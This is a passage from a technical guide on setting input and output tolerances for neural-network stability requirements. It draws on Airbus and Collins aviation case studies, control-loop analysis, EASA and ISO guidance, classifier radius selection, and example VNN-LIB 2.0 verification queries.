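The two parts of the tolerance give different limits at the threshold. An output of 10 may change by 1, but an output of 11 may change by only 0.55, and the limit doesn't return to 1 until the output reaches 20. Using the larger of the two limits everywhere would remove this drop. Nearly all the violations occurred at outputs above 10, though the researchers do not report how many were between 10 and 20.

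Before it had formal methods, Airbus judged stability by sampling inputs at random around each test point. Ducoffe and colleagues replaced this with three methods. They first run an attack, which searches for a violation by moving the loads step by step in the direction that changes an output most. If the attack finds none, they use a fast calculation of bounds to try to prove that no violation exists. They then use an exact solver to decide any remaining points. The table shows the results for 1,000 test points, for the two versions with published figures.

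| | 2 epochs | 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Points where the attack found a violation | 442 | 448 |
| Points proved stable by bounds | 554 | 529 |
| Points proved stable by the exact solver | 4 | 23 |
| Time for all three methods | 16.6 s | 320 s |
| Time for attack and exact solver | 19.8 s | 580 s |
| Time for bounds and exact solver | 267 s | 827 s |
| Time for exact solver alone | 267 s | 1,091 s |

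The attack found every unstable point, so the exact solver added no violations. The solver was still the slowest step for the 500-epoch network, taking 307 of the 320 seconds on just 23 points. Skipping the attack added a lot of time because bounds can't prove a violation, so the solver had to handle all the unstable points.

Longer training did not make the networks more stable. About 44% of the points failed for both versions in the table. A point fails if any of its 81 outputs fails, so even a low failure rate per output can fail many points. If outputs failed independently, a rate of 0.7% per output would fail 43% of the points. The actual failures are concentrated in certain outputs. In later slides, Ducoffe describes about 40% of the outputs as problematic and most of the others as naturally robust. A separate failure rate for each output is therefore more useful than one figure for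 the whole network.

### Testing the limit on a correct model

Ducoffe and colleagues conclude that looser limits are worth investigating. A simple calculation, not part of their study, shows why it helps to test such a limit on a function known to be correct.

Suppose the true stress is the sum of two loads, g(a, b) = a + b, and a model computes it perfectly. With loads of 100 and −80, the stress is 20. Changing each load by 5% can raise the first to 105 and the second to −76, which makes the stress 29. The requirement allows the stress to change by 5% of 20, which is 1, but it changes by 9, so a perfect model fails the requirement.

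The same happens whenever contributions to a weighted sum cancel. For g(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, changing every input by 5% can change the output by

0.05·(|w₁x₁| + … + |wₙxₙ|)

but above the threshold the requirement allows only

0.05·|w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ|

These are equal only if all the nonzero terms have the same sign. Otherwise the first is larger, and the correct function breaks the limit. In terms of the window, s = 9 and δ = 1, so a network can pass only if its error e is at least (9 − 1)/2 = 4, which is a fifth of the stress.

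This does not explain the failures at Airbus. Its networks are not simple sums, and their violations may be real instability. To find out, one could run the violating pairs through the original simulation. If the simulated stress changes as much as the network's output, the limit is too strict for the task; if it barely changes, the network is unstable. The simulation is slow, but it would only have to run on the pairs that failed.

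If the limit turns out to be wrong, the engineer can re-check the measurement error. Suppose the sensors measure each load to within 1 unit, whatever its size. The sum can then change by at most 2, and the engineer still has to decide whether the maintenance calculation can tolerate that. If the error really is 5% of each load, the change of 9 is unavoidable, and the engineer again has to choose between better sensors and a more tolerant system.

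### Bearing life at Collins Aerospace

The aerospace supplier Collins has published a second maintenance example, a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) turned the network's requirements into mathematical properties. These include stability under input changes and monotonicity, which fixes the direction an output may move when an input rises or falls.

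Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, wanted these properties to hold across the whole domain, but they checked them around the points of a test dataset, first by calculating bounds and then by searching for violations with simulation. They left the question of how well the test points represent the domain to future work. They released the networks and properties so that others could test verifiers on them.

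*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes the benchmark, with three versions of the network that take 400 to 800 inputs from sensor readings over time. In the stability properties, 2 to 16 of these inputs change by 5% to 40%. That could represent a few corrupted readings, but ordinary sensor noise affects every reading. A proof for 16 changed inputs gives no guarantee when all 400 change, even if each change is much smaller.

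The benchmark description gives no output tolerance, but an airline could derive one from its maintenance schedule. Suppose it replaces a bearing when its estimated remaining life falls below 100 flight hours, and the next opportunity to replace it may be 60 hours away. A bearing estimated at just over 100 hours stays in service and must last at least 60 hours, so the estimate can be too high by at most τ = 40 hours. If the network's own error is up to 15 hours, δ can be at most 25 hours.

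Collins developed the example with EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the estimates are for maintenance on the ground, and the project showed that formal methods can help verify stability. It also found that the tools need to handle larger networks.

### Networks in a control loop

Kirov and colleagues point out that they use "stability" in a different sense from control theory. The bearing estimator's output does not affect its next input, but a controller's output changes the state of the machine, and the new state becomes the controller's next input. A controller's error can therefore grow from step to step even if the network meets its output-change limit every time.

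A heated tank is enough to show how the limit enters the calculation. Let xₖ be the difference between the tank's temperature and that of its surroundings after k minutes, in °C. The tank keeps 80% of this difference each minute, and a network sets the heater to f(xₖ) kilowatts, each of which adds 0.5°C:

xₖ₊₁ = 0.8·xₖ + 0.5·f(xₖ)

Now compare two runs, x and y, that start at different temperatures. If the network has a Lipschitz limit L, the two heater settings differ by at most L times the difference in temperature. One minute later,

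|xₖ₊₁ − yₖ₊₁| ≤ (0.8 + 0.5·L)·|xₖ − yₖ|

The difference shrinks every minute if 0.8 + 0.5·L is below 1, which holds when L is below 0.4 kilowatts per °C. With L = 0.3, the difference shrinks by at least 5% each minute, and all runs settle at the same temperature. This is a simple case of what control engineers call a small-gain condition. For a system with several state variables, xₖ₊₁ = A·xₖ + B·f(xₖ), the corresponding condition is ‖A‖ + ‖B‖·L < 1, with matrix norms that match the vector norms used for L.

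The condition doesn't guarantee that the runs settle at the right temperature. A network that always returns 4 kilowatts has L = 0 and brings every run to 10°C above the surroundings, even if the desired temperature is different.

A fixed cap gives a weaker result at the same ratio of kilowatts to degrees. With ε = 0.5°C and δ = 0.2 kilowatts, two runs at most 0.5°C apart are at most 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5°C apart a minute later, so they stay close but may never converge. A larger δ could let them drift more than ε apart, and then the cap would no longer apply directly. The largest safe ratio is δ/ε = 0.4 kilowatts per °C, which is also the value that L must stay below.

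Measurement error accumulates in a loop as well. Suppose L = 0.3 and the thermometer is off by up to 0.2°C. In a single minute, the error changes the tank's temperature by at most 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03°C. But up to 95% of each deviation carries over to the next minute, so the total can approach 0.03 / (1 − 0.95) = 0.6°C, three times the thermometer's error. If the process accepts only 0.3°C, L has to be at most 0.24, because

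0.5 × 0.24 × 0.2 / (1 − 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.24) = 0.3

An engineer who had looked only at one minute would have accepted a much larger L.

The small-gain condition can also be far too strict, because a Lipschitz limit ignores the direction of a change. A sensible controller reduces the heating as the tank gets warmer. If it does so at a steady rate of k kilowatts per °C, the difference between two runs is multiplied by |0.8 − 0.5·k| each minute. This difference shrinks for every positive k below 3.6, but the small-gain condition requires k to be below 0.4.

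For a machine that is unstable without control, such as a rocket balancing on its engine, the condition cannot hold. If the factor in the example were 1.1 instead of 0.8, then 1.1 + 0.5·L would exceed 1 for every L. A relational requirement can still work, but it has to set a minimum response as well as a maximum, because even a constant network meets every upper limit. For example, it could require the heating to fall by at least 1 and at most 3 kilowatts for each extra degree. The difference between two runs is then multiplied by a number between 1.1 − 1.5 = −0.4 and 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6, so at least 40% of it disappears each minute.

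Where a model of the machine is available, a verifier can check the whole control loop directly. One set of problems in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* provides a controller for a drone that moves in two dimensions and a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number. If this number falls at every step, the drone approaches its target state. The verifier can check each step separately, so it needs no limit on how much the controller's output changes, and the calculation accounts for the direction of the control. However, a small ReLU network approximates the drone's physics, so the proof applies to the real drone only if somebody has allowed for the approximation error.

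### What EASA and ISO ask for

EASA set out its expectations in March 2024 in Issue 2 of its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Under Objective LM-12, the applicant (the organisation seeking approval) should verify the stability of the trained network across its whole operational design domain, the set of conditions it is designed for. Under Objective IMP-09, the applicant should do the same for the inference model, the version converted to run on the final hardware. Both checks should cover expected disturbances, such as sensor noise, in normal conditions and edge cases.

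The second check is necessary because conversion can change the outputs slightly, for example through less precise arithmetic. If no output changes by more than c, a limit δ proved for the trained network guarantees only a limit of δ + 2c for the converted one. With δ = 0.3 and c = 0.01, the guaranteed limit is 0.32. The system must also tolerate the extra error, so the top of the window for the trained network falls from τ − e to τ − e − c.

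Issue 2 does not prescribe values for ε or δ. Under objective LM-02, applicants define and document the acceptable levels themselves, and the size of the disturbance should be representative of the operational design domain. This is consistent with the practice of taking ε from measured error.

Covering the whole domain is harder than choosing the numbers. The Airbus and Collins studies both checked the regions around test points, and Issue 2 describes formal methods as apparently limited to local evaluations. In the Collins presentation *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) proposes that critical applications start with networks that take a few numerical sensor inputs with known ranges, and leave images for later.

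EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, reports that the agency published a proposed Issue 3 of its guidance on 3 June 2026. Applicants should check the current wording of LM-12 and IMP-09 in that issue. In November 2025, the agency had proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

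The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers formal methods for checking the robustness of neural networks. It requires anyone who wants to prove that a network copes with noisy inputs to express a stability property (ISO/IEC, 2023). The property can be used to check whether the output change stays below a threshold, or to find how large a domain the network is stable on. The clause that defines the property sets no threshold, and it advises against using such properties for chaotic systems, where a tiny change in the input can greatly change the correct output. In terms of the window, s is then large even for a very small ε.

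A third part of the standard, on statistical methods, was a draft for comment in December 2025. The draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) also lets the organisation set its own thresholds, which it must choose before the assessment, according to the task and its context, and justify in writing. The draft uses "stability" for an output that does not change at all and "sensitivity" for one that stays within a certain range. It would therefore class a limit on output change as a sensitivity requirement, while EASA classes it as a stability requirement.

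For a network in a control loop, the draft adds a property called reachability, which concerns the states a system can reach over a sequence of steps. It recommends statistical tests of this property only when the network has few outputs, because sampling can easily miss a dangerous sequence.

The draft also lets an organisation wait until the design stage to choose a threshold and then base it on the network's measured performance, which is a weak basis for δ. If an early version of the car's network changes its output by up to 0.5, a threshold of 0.5 is easy to justify from the measurements, even though the car can tolerate no more than 0.35.

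## Setting the margin for a classifier

A radar's stated accuracy can supply ε, and a car's limit on acceleration errors can supply δ. An image classifier usually has neither, so its tolerances have to come from the labels and scores. The input tolerance ε should stay below the distance at which the correct answer changes, because beyond that distance an unchanged label is wrong. The output tolerance δ should be less than half the score gap on the inputs whose labels matter, because a larger change can flip the label.

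Tramèr and colleagues write ε*(x) for the size of the smallest change that turns x into an input of another class. Nobody can look this number up, because it depends on how people would label images that may not exist yet. Engineers can estimate it by measuring the distances between labelled examples or by asking people to label altered images. The two methods can give very different estimates.

### Distances between classes in image datasets

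Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured distances between images with different labels in four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs in nine broad classes). For every training and test image, they found the ∞-norm distance to the nearest training image with a different label, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

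| Dataset | ε in typical experiments | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Half the smaller distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

The last column gives the ε at which the regions around two examples of different classes begin to touch. The typical ε is below this value in all four datasets, so label robustness can be required at every example without contradiction. This holds only after a few bad images are removed. Restricted ImageNet contains the same photograph twice, labelled once as a cat and once as a dog, so no ε can satisfy the requirement for both copies.

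Yang and colleagues prove that such separation makes a robust and accurate classifier possible. If examples of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier can score each class by the distance from the input x to the nearest example of that class, divided by r, and choose the class with the lowest score. At an example of class y, the score of y is 0 and every other score is at least 2. Moving the input by less than r changes each score by less than 1, so the score of y stays below 1 and the others stay above 1. The classifier is correct at every point closer than r to an example, and its scores have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. For CIFAR-10, r can be 0.106, which gives a bound of about 9.4.

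Real networks were much steeper. For each test image, the researchers searched within ε for the largest ratio of output change to input change, and averaged the results. (They summed the changes in all the outputs, so the figures are not directly comparable with 9.4.) On CIFAR-10 the average was 426 after ordinary training and 13 after training with a strong penalty on output changes. Under attack, the first network classified no images correctly and the second 49%. However, smoother networks were not always more accurate under attack. One MNIST network with an average of 2.9 classified 94% of attacked images correctly, while a steeper one with an average of 7.8 classified 97% correctly.

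Yang and colleagues conclude that training for robustness usually reduces accuracy because of the training methods, since the data allow a classifier to be both accurate and robust. As a further check, they trained networks with access to the test images. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network was 100% accurate, and 99.99% accurate under attack. This shows that a network of ordinary size can represent such a classifier for those images, but not that training could find one without seeing them.

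### What the distances leave out

The theorem covers every input that could occur, but the measurements cover only samples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that close pairs from different classes may exist but be too rare to appear in a test set. Sample measurements are enough for predicting a test score, but not for a requirement that covers untested inputs.

Their own control experiment suggests a second problem. When they gave the images random labels, the smallest distance in CIFAR-10 between training images with different labels fell from 0.212 to 0.125, and the smallest from test to training images was 0.098. Both are well above 2 × 0.031 = 0.062, so by the same argument a perfectly robust classifier exists even for random labels. The average distance barely changed, from 0.479 to 0.476.

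The ∞-norm explains much of this. It records only the largest difference among the 3,072 numbers that make up a CIFAR-10 image, and two separate photographs nearly always differ a lot in at least one of them. A large separation therefore mostly means that the dataset contains few near-duplicates. Passing the check is weak evidence that ε suits the task, but the check is still worth running because a failure exposes mislabelled images or an impossible ε.

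The half-distance rule also assumes that the answer doesn't change before the midpoint between two examples. If a 7 and a 9 are 0.74 apart, the rule treats everything within 0.37 of the 7 as a 7, but people might already see a 9 at a distance of 0.2.

### When people change their answer

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST. For each of 100 test images, a program found the closest image of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it as a guide for changing the original by up to ε per pixel. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand in a simple editor. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits. An alteration counted as a change of class if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

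| ε | Class changed, altered by program | Class changed, altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

None of the unaltered digits changed class. At least a fifth of the images could be turned into a different digit within an ε of 0.3, even though the distances in the dataset seemed to allow an ε of 0.37. The likely reason, according to Tramèr and colleagues, is that MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so even an unlimited supply of them might never include the altered images, which people can read easily.

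An ε this large makes a network worse at labeling images as people do. On the images that had changed class at 0.3, an ordinary network's labels matched people's labels 33% of the time. The labels of a network trained to keep its label within 0.3 never matched, because it had learned to ignore the changes that people use to tell digits apart. Even networks trained for an ε below 0.1 did worse on the altered images than an ordinary one, so a smaller ε reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

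The figures in the table are minimums because they count only the alterations that somebody found. At 0.4, a person with an editor succeeded more than twice as often as the program. An engineer who repeats the experiment for another task should therefore choose an ε clearly below the value at which labels start to change. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gives an absolute ceiling of 0.5, since anyone who may change each pixel by more than that can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

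On CIFAR-10 the problem appears at a much smaller radius of 8/255, or 0.031, which is less than a third of the 0.106 that the distances between examples allow. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images on which an attack within this radius had fooled their best network, and judged that 727 no longer fitted their original label. For 39% of the 727, most of the raters made the same wrong choice as the network. Leaving out all 727 raised the network's accuracy under attack from 73.7% to 79.5%, so part of its apparent weakness came from the test. The exact count is uncertain because the raters were three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4.

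No choice of ε solves this completely, because a norm can assign the same size to very different changes. Tramèr and colleagues alter a photograph of a goldfinch in two ways, once by replacing the bird with a pineapple and once by adding random noise of equal size in the 2-norm. A radius large enough to cover the noise also covers the pineapple. They prove that finding a distance that always agrees with people is as hard as the classification task itself, because one could use such a distance to classify any input by its nearest labelled example.

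### Where 8/255 came from

The usual radii predate these experiments. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) notes that digital images often store each pixel in 8 bits, which discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the range, and argues that a classifier should therefore not react to smaller changes. The argument is sound and would apply to other sensors too, but it supports a radius of about 1/255, an eighth of the one now in use.

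Larger values were based on what people can see. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) describes the early thresholds as proxies for whether anyone would notice the change and whether the class would change. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) tried changes from 2 to 128 on the scale of 255, then kept to 16 or less. Changes of that size looked like faint noise at most but already caused many errors. Later that year, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio reported results at 2, 4, 8 and 16 in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016).

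Mądry and colleagues then used 8 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST, with the general aim that the allowed changes should reflect perceptual similarity. Their networks became a standard target for new attacks, and the radii spread with them. For *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust networks, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) took thresholds from the literature, using 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. They explicitly assume that changes within these thresholds should not alter the true label of any normal input.

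That assumption is a task argument, but little evidence supports it. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) judged CIFAR-10 images by eye and estimated that changes become visible at 16/255 and make the class unrecognisable at 30/255. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) treats 0.125, or about 32/255, as enough to change the class of a CIFAR-10 image. By these estimates 8/255 is well within the safe range, but the count by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that it is slightly too large for some images. The MNIST radius is harder to defend, because the 2018 paper lists 0.3 both as its normal training radius and among the changes large enough to alter the true class.

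*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that a suitable distance and ε may vary significantly from one task to another. For example, a change of 8/255 that nobody would notice in an ordinary photograph could hide a faint shadow on an X-ray.

*SORA* (2026), a paper on faster robust training, keeps the radius ε at 8/255 for all but one of its datasets, in line with earlier work. It lowers ε to 3/255 for a set of greyscale tissue images so that the changes stay invisible and do not alter the true label. This is the right kind of reason, though a test with people who can read tissue images would make it stronger.

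*Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) says that researchers often choose ε arbitrarily. It instead increases ε for each network, dataset and norm until accuracy falls to a third of its normal value. A network that is normally 90% accurate, for example, gets the ε at which it is 30% accurate. This achieves the paper's aim of making attacks in different norms comparable. The method would be useless as a requirement, because a more robust network would get a larger ε and still fall to a third of its normal accuracy.

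### Choosing δ from the score gaps

Once ε is fixed, the engineer can take δ, here the limit on the change in each logit, from the network's score gaps. The one decision to make is what share of the correctly classified inputs must keep their label. The rest is counting:

1. Run the network on held-out examples, meaning labelled ones that played no part in training, and keep those it classifies correctly.
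2. Calculate the score gap for each and sort the gaps.
3. Find the largest gap that the chosen share of examples reaches or exceeds.
4. Set δ below half of that gap.

Held-out examples matter because networks tend to be more confident on their training data, so using that data to set δ would make it too large. Misclassified examples are left out because keeping a wrong label stable has no value.

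Suppose ten correctly classified examples have these gaps:

0.1, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.4, 1.9, 2.3, 2.8, 3.4, 4.2

If nine of the ten must keep their label, the relevant gap is 0.5, because nine gaps are at least that large. Then δ must be below 0.25, so 0.24 would work. The table gives the results for other shares. It also covers a limit on the 2-norm of the change in the logits, which requires the gap to exceed √2·δ.

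| Share that must keep its label | Relevant gap | δ for each logit, below | δ in the 2-norm, below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 70% | 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.78 |

Ten examples are too few in practice. On average, only 9/11 (82%) of new correctly classified inputs have a gap at least as large as the second smallest of ten. With 1,000 examples, the same rule gives an average of 89.9%, and the true share will usually be within two percentage points of that. These shares cover only correctly classified inputs, so if the network is 95% accurate, 90% of the correctly classified inputs is only 85.5% of all inputs.

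If δ is set from a single percentile across all classes, and one of ten classes is rare or difficult, all of that class's examples could fall in the unprotected 10%. Sorting the gaps separately for each class and using the smallest resulting δ prevents this.

The gaps between a network's scores measure how much the scores can change before a label changes, not how much they do change. Taking δ from these gaps therefore avoids the mistake of setting a threshold slightly above the measured output change. A network with gaps of 0.5 whose logits move by 3 still fails. However, δ is valid only for the network it came from. Retraining or rescaling changes the gaps, so the specification keeps the share fixed and δ must be recomputed for each version.

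### How small δ can be

When the limit covers all pairs in a convex domain, δ also has a minimum. Take two examples of different classes at distance d. As before, N = ⌈d/ε⌉ steps of at most ε lead from one to the other. Along the way, the first class's lead over the second has to go from at least the first score gap to at most minus the second. Each step can reduce the lead by at most 2δ. Therefore

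first gap + second gap ≤ 2δN

and the average of the two gaps is at most δN.

For the closest pair in CIFAR-10, d = 0.212. With ε = 8/255, N is 7, so if δ = 0.24, a network's average gap on those two images is at most 1.68. Both labels can be safe, since each gap only has to exceed 2δ = 0.48. If d is between ε and 2ε, N is 2 and the average gap is at most 2δ, so the two gaps can't both exceed 2δ and at least one label has no guarantee. The rule that classes must be more than 2ε apart therefore also applies to output-change limits when they have to protect labels.

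### From a Lipschitz limit to a radius

With a Lipschitz bound L in the 2-norm, the score-gap condition gives a safe radius of gap / (√2·L). For a gap of 0.5 and L = 1, the radius is about 0.35. If L = 1 holds with the ∞-norm for both inputs and outputs, the radius is 0.25.

A radius of 0.35 in the 2-norm allows one pixel of a 28-by-28 image to change by 0.35, but if the change is spread evenly over all 784 pixels, each can change by only 0.35/28 = 0.0125, or about 3/255.

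The same calculation can start from the required ε and give the gap needed. With L = 1, a task that requires ε = 0.5 needs a gap greater than √2 × 0.5, or about 0.71. Eight of the ten invented examples pass. The other two may also be stable, because the real distance to the boundary can be larger than the radius the formula guarantees.

The engineer should take ε from the task and compare this radius with it. The radius describes the network, so using it as ε would set a requirement that every network meets. If people start to see a different digit at a distance of 0.2, a guaranteed radius of 0.35 is a defect, because the network is certain to keep its label where the label should change.

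### Ambiguous inputs

Some inputs should not have a stable label. If six people out of ten read a scrawled digit as a 7 and four as a 9, a slight change to the pen stroke could reasonably reverse the majority. The probability the network assigns to 7 should then change gradually, perhaps from 60% to 50% and then 40%.

An output-change limit prevents large jumps in the probabilities used downstream, although the label may still flip. In the example with δ = 0.24, the lead of one class over another can change by at most 0.48. With two classes, that changes a probability by at most 12 percentage points, even where the network is undecided.

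Requiring a stable label for every example would make δ too small. The one example with a gap of 0.1 would force δ below 0.05, which would limit the average gap for the closest pair of CIFAR-10 images to 7 × 0.05 = 0.35. Keeping the label of one unclear photograph stable would therefore require the network to give nearly tied scores on two clear ones.

A small gap may mean that the network is bad at digits written with a thick pen, even if the input isn't ambiguous. Disagreement among people is a better test of ambiguity, but it requires several labels per example. MNIST has few ambiguous digits by this standard. In the study by Tramèr and colleagues, all the raters agreed on 98 of 100 unmodified images. The engineer can leave the disputed examples out of the share that must keep its label, but should report how many there were.

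### Radii that vary by input or class

Since ε*(x) differs between inputs, a single ε has to be small enough for the input with the smallest ε*(x). In CIFAR-10, the average distance from a training image to the nearest image of another class is 0.479, more than twice the minimum of 0.212. A radius based on the closest pair may therefore be much smaller than most images allow, and a requirement that uses it doesn't check inputs beyond that radius.

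*Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (2026) derives a radius for each input of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the closest training example. Let h be the distance from x to the nearest example of the predicted class, and m the distance to the nearest example of any other class. If moving the input by t changes each distance by at most κt, the difference m − h shrinks by at most 2κt. The label is therefore safe as long as

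t < (m − h) / (2κ)

With h = 0.2, m = 0.8 and κ = 1, the radius is 0.3. Like the Lipschitz radius, this is a guarantee about one classifier. Someone could use the formula to propose an ε for each input from its distances to trusted examples, but that ε would depend on the formula's assumption that the answer changes halfway between classes.

Setting one radius per class is a simpler compromise. If people confuse altered 1s with 7s at 0.15 but still recognise altered 0s at 0.3, the 0s can have a larger ε. However, the true class of a new input is unknown, and if the predicted class is used instead, a misclassification could determine the radius. When both inputs vary, the specification also needs a rule for which radius applies to a pair. Using the smaller of the two keeps the condition symmetric and never requires stability beyond either input's limit.

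### The case for one radius

If ε represents a disturbance, it should usually be the same for every input. A camera's noise, for example, does not depend on which digit is in front of it. If the noise is larger than ε*(x) for some inputs, using a smaller radius there would hide the fact that the noise makes them indistinguishable.

A single radius is also harder to manipulate. When each of thousands of images has its own radius, a developer can quietly lower the radius for those on which the network fails. A single radius also makes networks easier to compare. Croce and colleagues could rank results from more than 120 networks only because each ranking uses one fixed radius. For most specifications, these advantages outweigh the loss of detail, provided that ε is small enough for nearly all inputs and the engineer lists the exceptions.

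Specifying a single radius is a problem because developers aim for it. Kurakin and colleagues found that networks trained at one fixed ε became robust only to that value, and recommended drawing ε at random for each training example. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, trained at ε = 0.3, lost accuracy sharply just above that value. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) therefore recommends reporting a curve that shows the share of inputs the network still classifies correctly at each ε. Two such curves can cross. If one network classifies 70% of inputs correctly at 4/255 and 40% at 8/255, and another classifies 65% and 50%, the better choice depends on ε, so the engineer has to choose ε based on the task before seeing the results.

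## Writing the requirement in a specification language

After choosing the domain, ε and δ, the engineer has to write them in a form a verifier can read. Many verifiers accept VNN-LIB, a language that lets different tools work on the same problems. It had no direct way to compare two runs of a network until version 2.0 came out in December 2025.

### Describing the counterexample

A VNN-LIB file, or query, describes the counterexample that the verifier should look for, so it contains the negation of the limit:

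there are x and x' in D with ‖x − x'‖ ≤ ε and ‖f(x) − f(x')‖ > δ

The condition on the outputs changes direction, but the condition on the inputs stays the same because a pair of inputs more than ε apart cannot violate the requirement.

If the verifier finds such a pair, it returns "satisfiable" (sat) and the two inputs. If it proves that no such pair exists, it returns "unsatisfiable" (unsat), and the requirement holds. These terms are easy to misread because a network that satisfies its requirement gets the result "unsatisfiable". The result tables in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* use the same terms, and list 1,982 unsat results (proofs) and 1,182 sat results (counterexamples) in the main track for the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN.

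### Merging two copies by hand

VNN-LIB 1.0 assumed one network with one input vector and one output vector. Every variable beginning with X belonged to that input and every variable beginning with Y to that output, so a query had no separate variable names for the input and output of a second run.

People got around this by doing self-composition by hand, merging two copies of the network into one model file before verification. These files are usually in ONNX, a common format for trained networks. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object that the verifier cannot use information about one copy when it analyses the other. They also point out that the merged file is not the file that runs in the product. A mistake in the merging could therefore mean that the proof does not apply to the real network.

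The condition |x − x'| ≤ ε was also a problem because it links two variables. According to the competition report, version 1.0 could not express linear arithmetic constraints, but Roy and colleagues write that version 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as version 1.0. No formal grammar existed to settle the matter, and each tool's parser accepted slightly different queries.

The most portable solution was to give each variable fixed bounds and build everything else into the network. Two competition benchmarks did this for other kinds of requirements. In one, a network steers a taxiing aircraft and its permitted output depends on its input, so the designers added a connection that copies the input to the output. In the other, a network predicts the settings of a power grid, and the designers built the grid's sines and cosines into the model because VNN-LIB had no trigonometric functions.

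### What version 2.0 adds

*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version on 14 December 2025. Roy and colleagues published its theoretical foundations in May 2026 and formalised the language in Agda, a proof assistant, to check that its rules are consistent.

A query now starts with a version number, followed by one or more network declarations and then a list of assertions. Each declaration names a network and gives the name, number type and shape of every input and output. The user matches declarations to model files when starting the verifier, so the same query still works after somebody retrains the network or exports it again with different internal names.

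The most important addition for a relational requirement is `equal-to`, which marks a second declaration as another run of the same model. The user must supply the same file for both declarations, which prevents accidental mismatches. `equal-to` also allows the verifier to reuse bounds from one copy in the other. The two declarations must have matching shapes and number types. A third run has to refer to the first declaration, because `equal-to` cannot point to a declaration that itself contains `equal-to`.

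The related keyword `isomorphic-to` is for two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. An engineer could use it to bound the output difference c between a trained network and its converted version, if the conversion keeps the structure.

A query can declare its values as `float32` or `float64`, two precisions of computer arithmetic, or as `real`. Many verifiers treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, although computers round at almost every step. Declaring `real` explicitly permits this treatment, which used to be assumed, but the result may not hold for the rounded network. A query that uses `real` must use it throughout.

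Under VNN-LIB's formal semantics, a query is satisfiable if some choice of inputs makes every assertion true. This definition depends on what the model file computes, but ONNX has no formal semantics. Roy and colleagues therefore define VNN-LIB relative to a "network theory", a description of the model format that can change with each ONNX version. A record of a verification should include the version numbers of both VNN-LIB and ONNX.

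### A complete query

The following query looks for a counterexample for the small network on the domain from −1 to 1, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.3.

```
(vnnlib-version 2.0)

; First run of the network
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X1 real [1,1])
  (declare-output Y1 real [1,1]))

; Second run of the same network
(declare-network f_copy
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input  X2 real [1,1])
  (declare-output Y2 real [1,1]))

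; Domain: both inputs lie between -1 and 1
(assert (>= X1[0,0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X1[0,0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X2[0,0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X2[0,0] 1.0))

; The inputs are at most 0.1 apart
(assert (<= (- X1[0,0] X2[0,0]) 0.1))
(assert (<= (- X2[0,0] X1[0,0]) 0.1))

; The outputs are more than 0.3 apart
(assert (or (> (- Y1[0,0] Y2[0,0]) 0.3)
            (> (- Y2[0,0] Y1[0,0]) 0.3)))
```

Operators come before their arguments, so `(- X1[0,0] X2[0,0])` means x − x'. The shape `[1,1]` describes a table with one row and one column, and `[0,0]` selects its only entry, because indexing starts at zero.

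Some details of the syntax need care. It is safest to copy the punctuation of the version line from one of the competition's own files. Lines that begin with a semicolon are comments. Roy and colleagues use them in a version 1.0 example but do not include them in the grammar for 2.0, so a strict parser may reject them. Names can contain letters, digits and underscores but no hyphens. (The published example of `equal-to` breaks this rule by calling its second network `f-copy`.)

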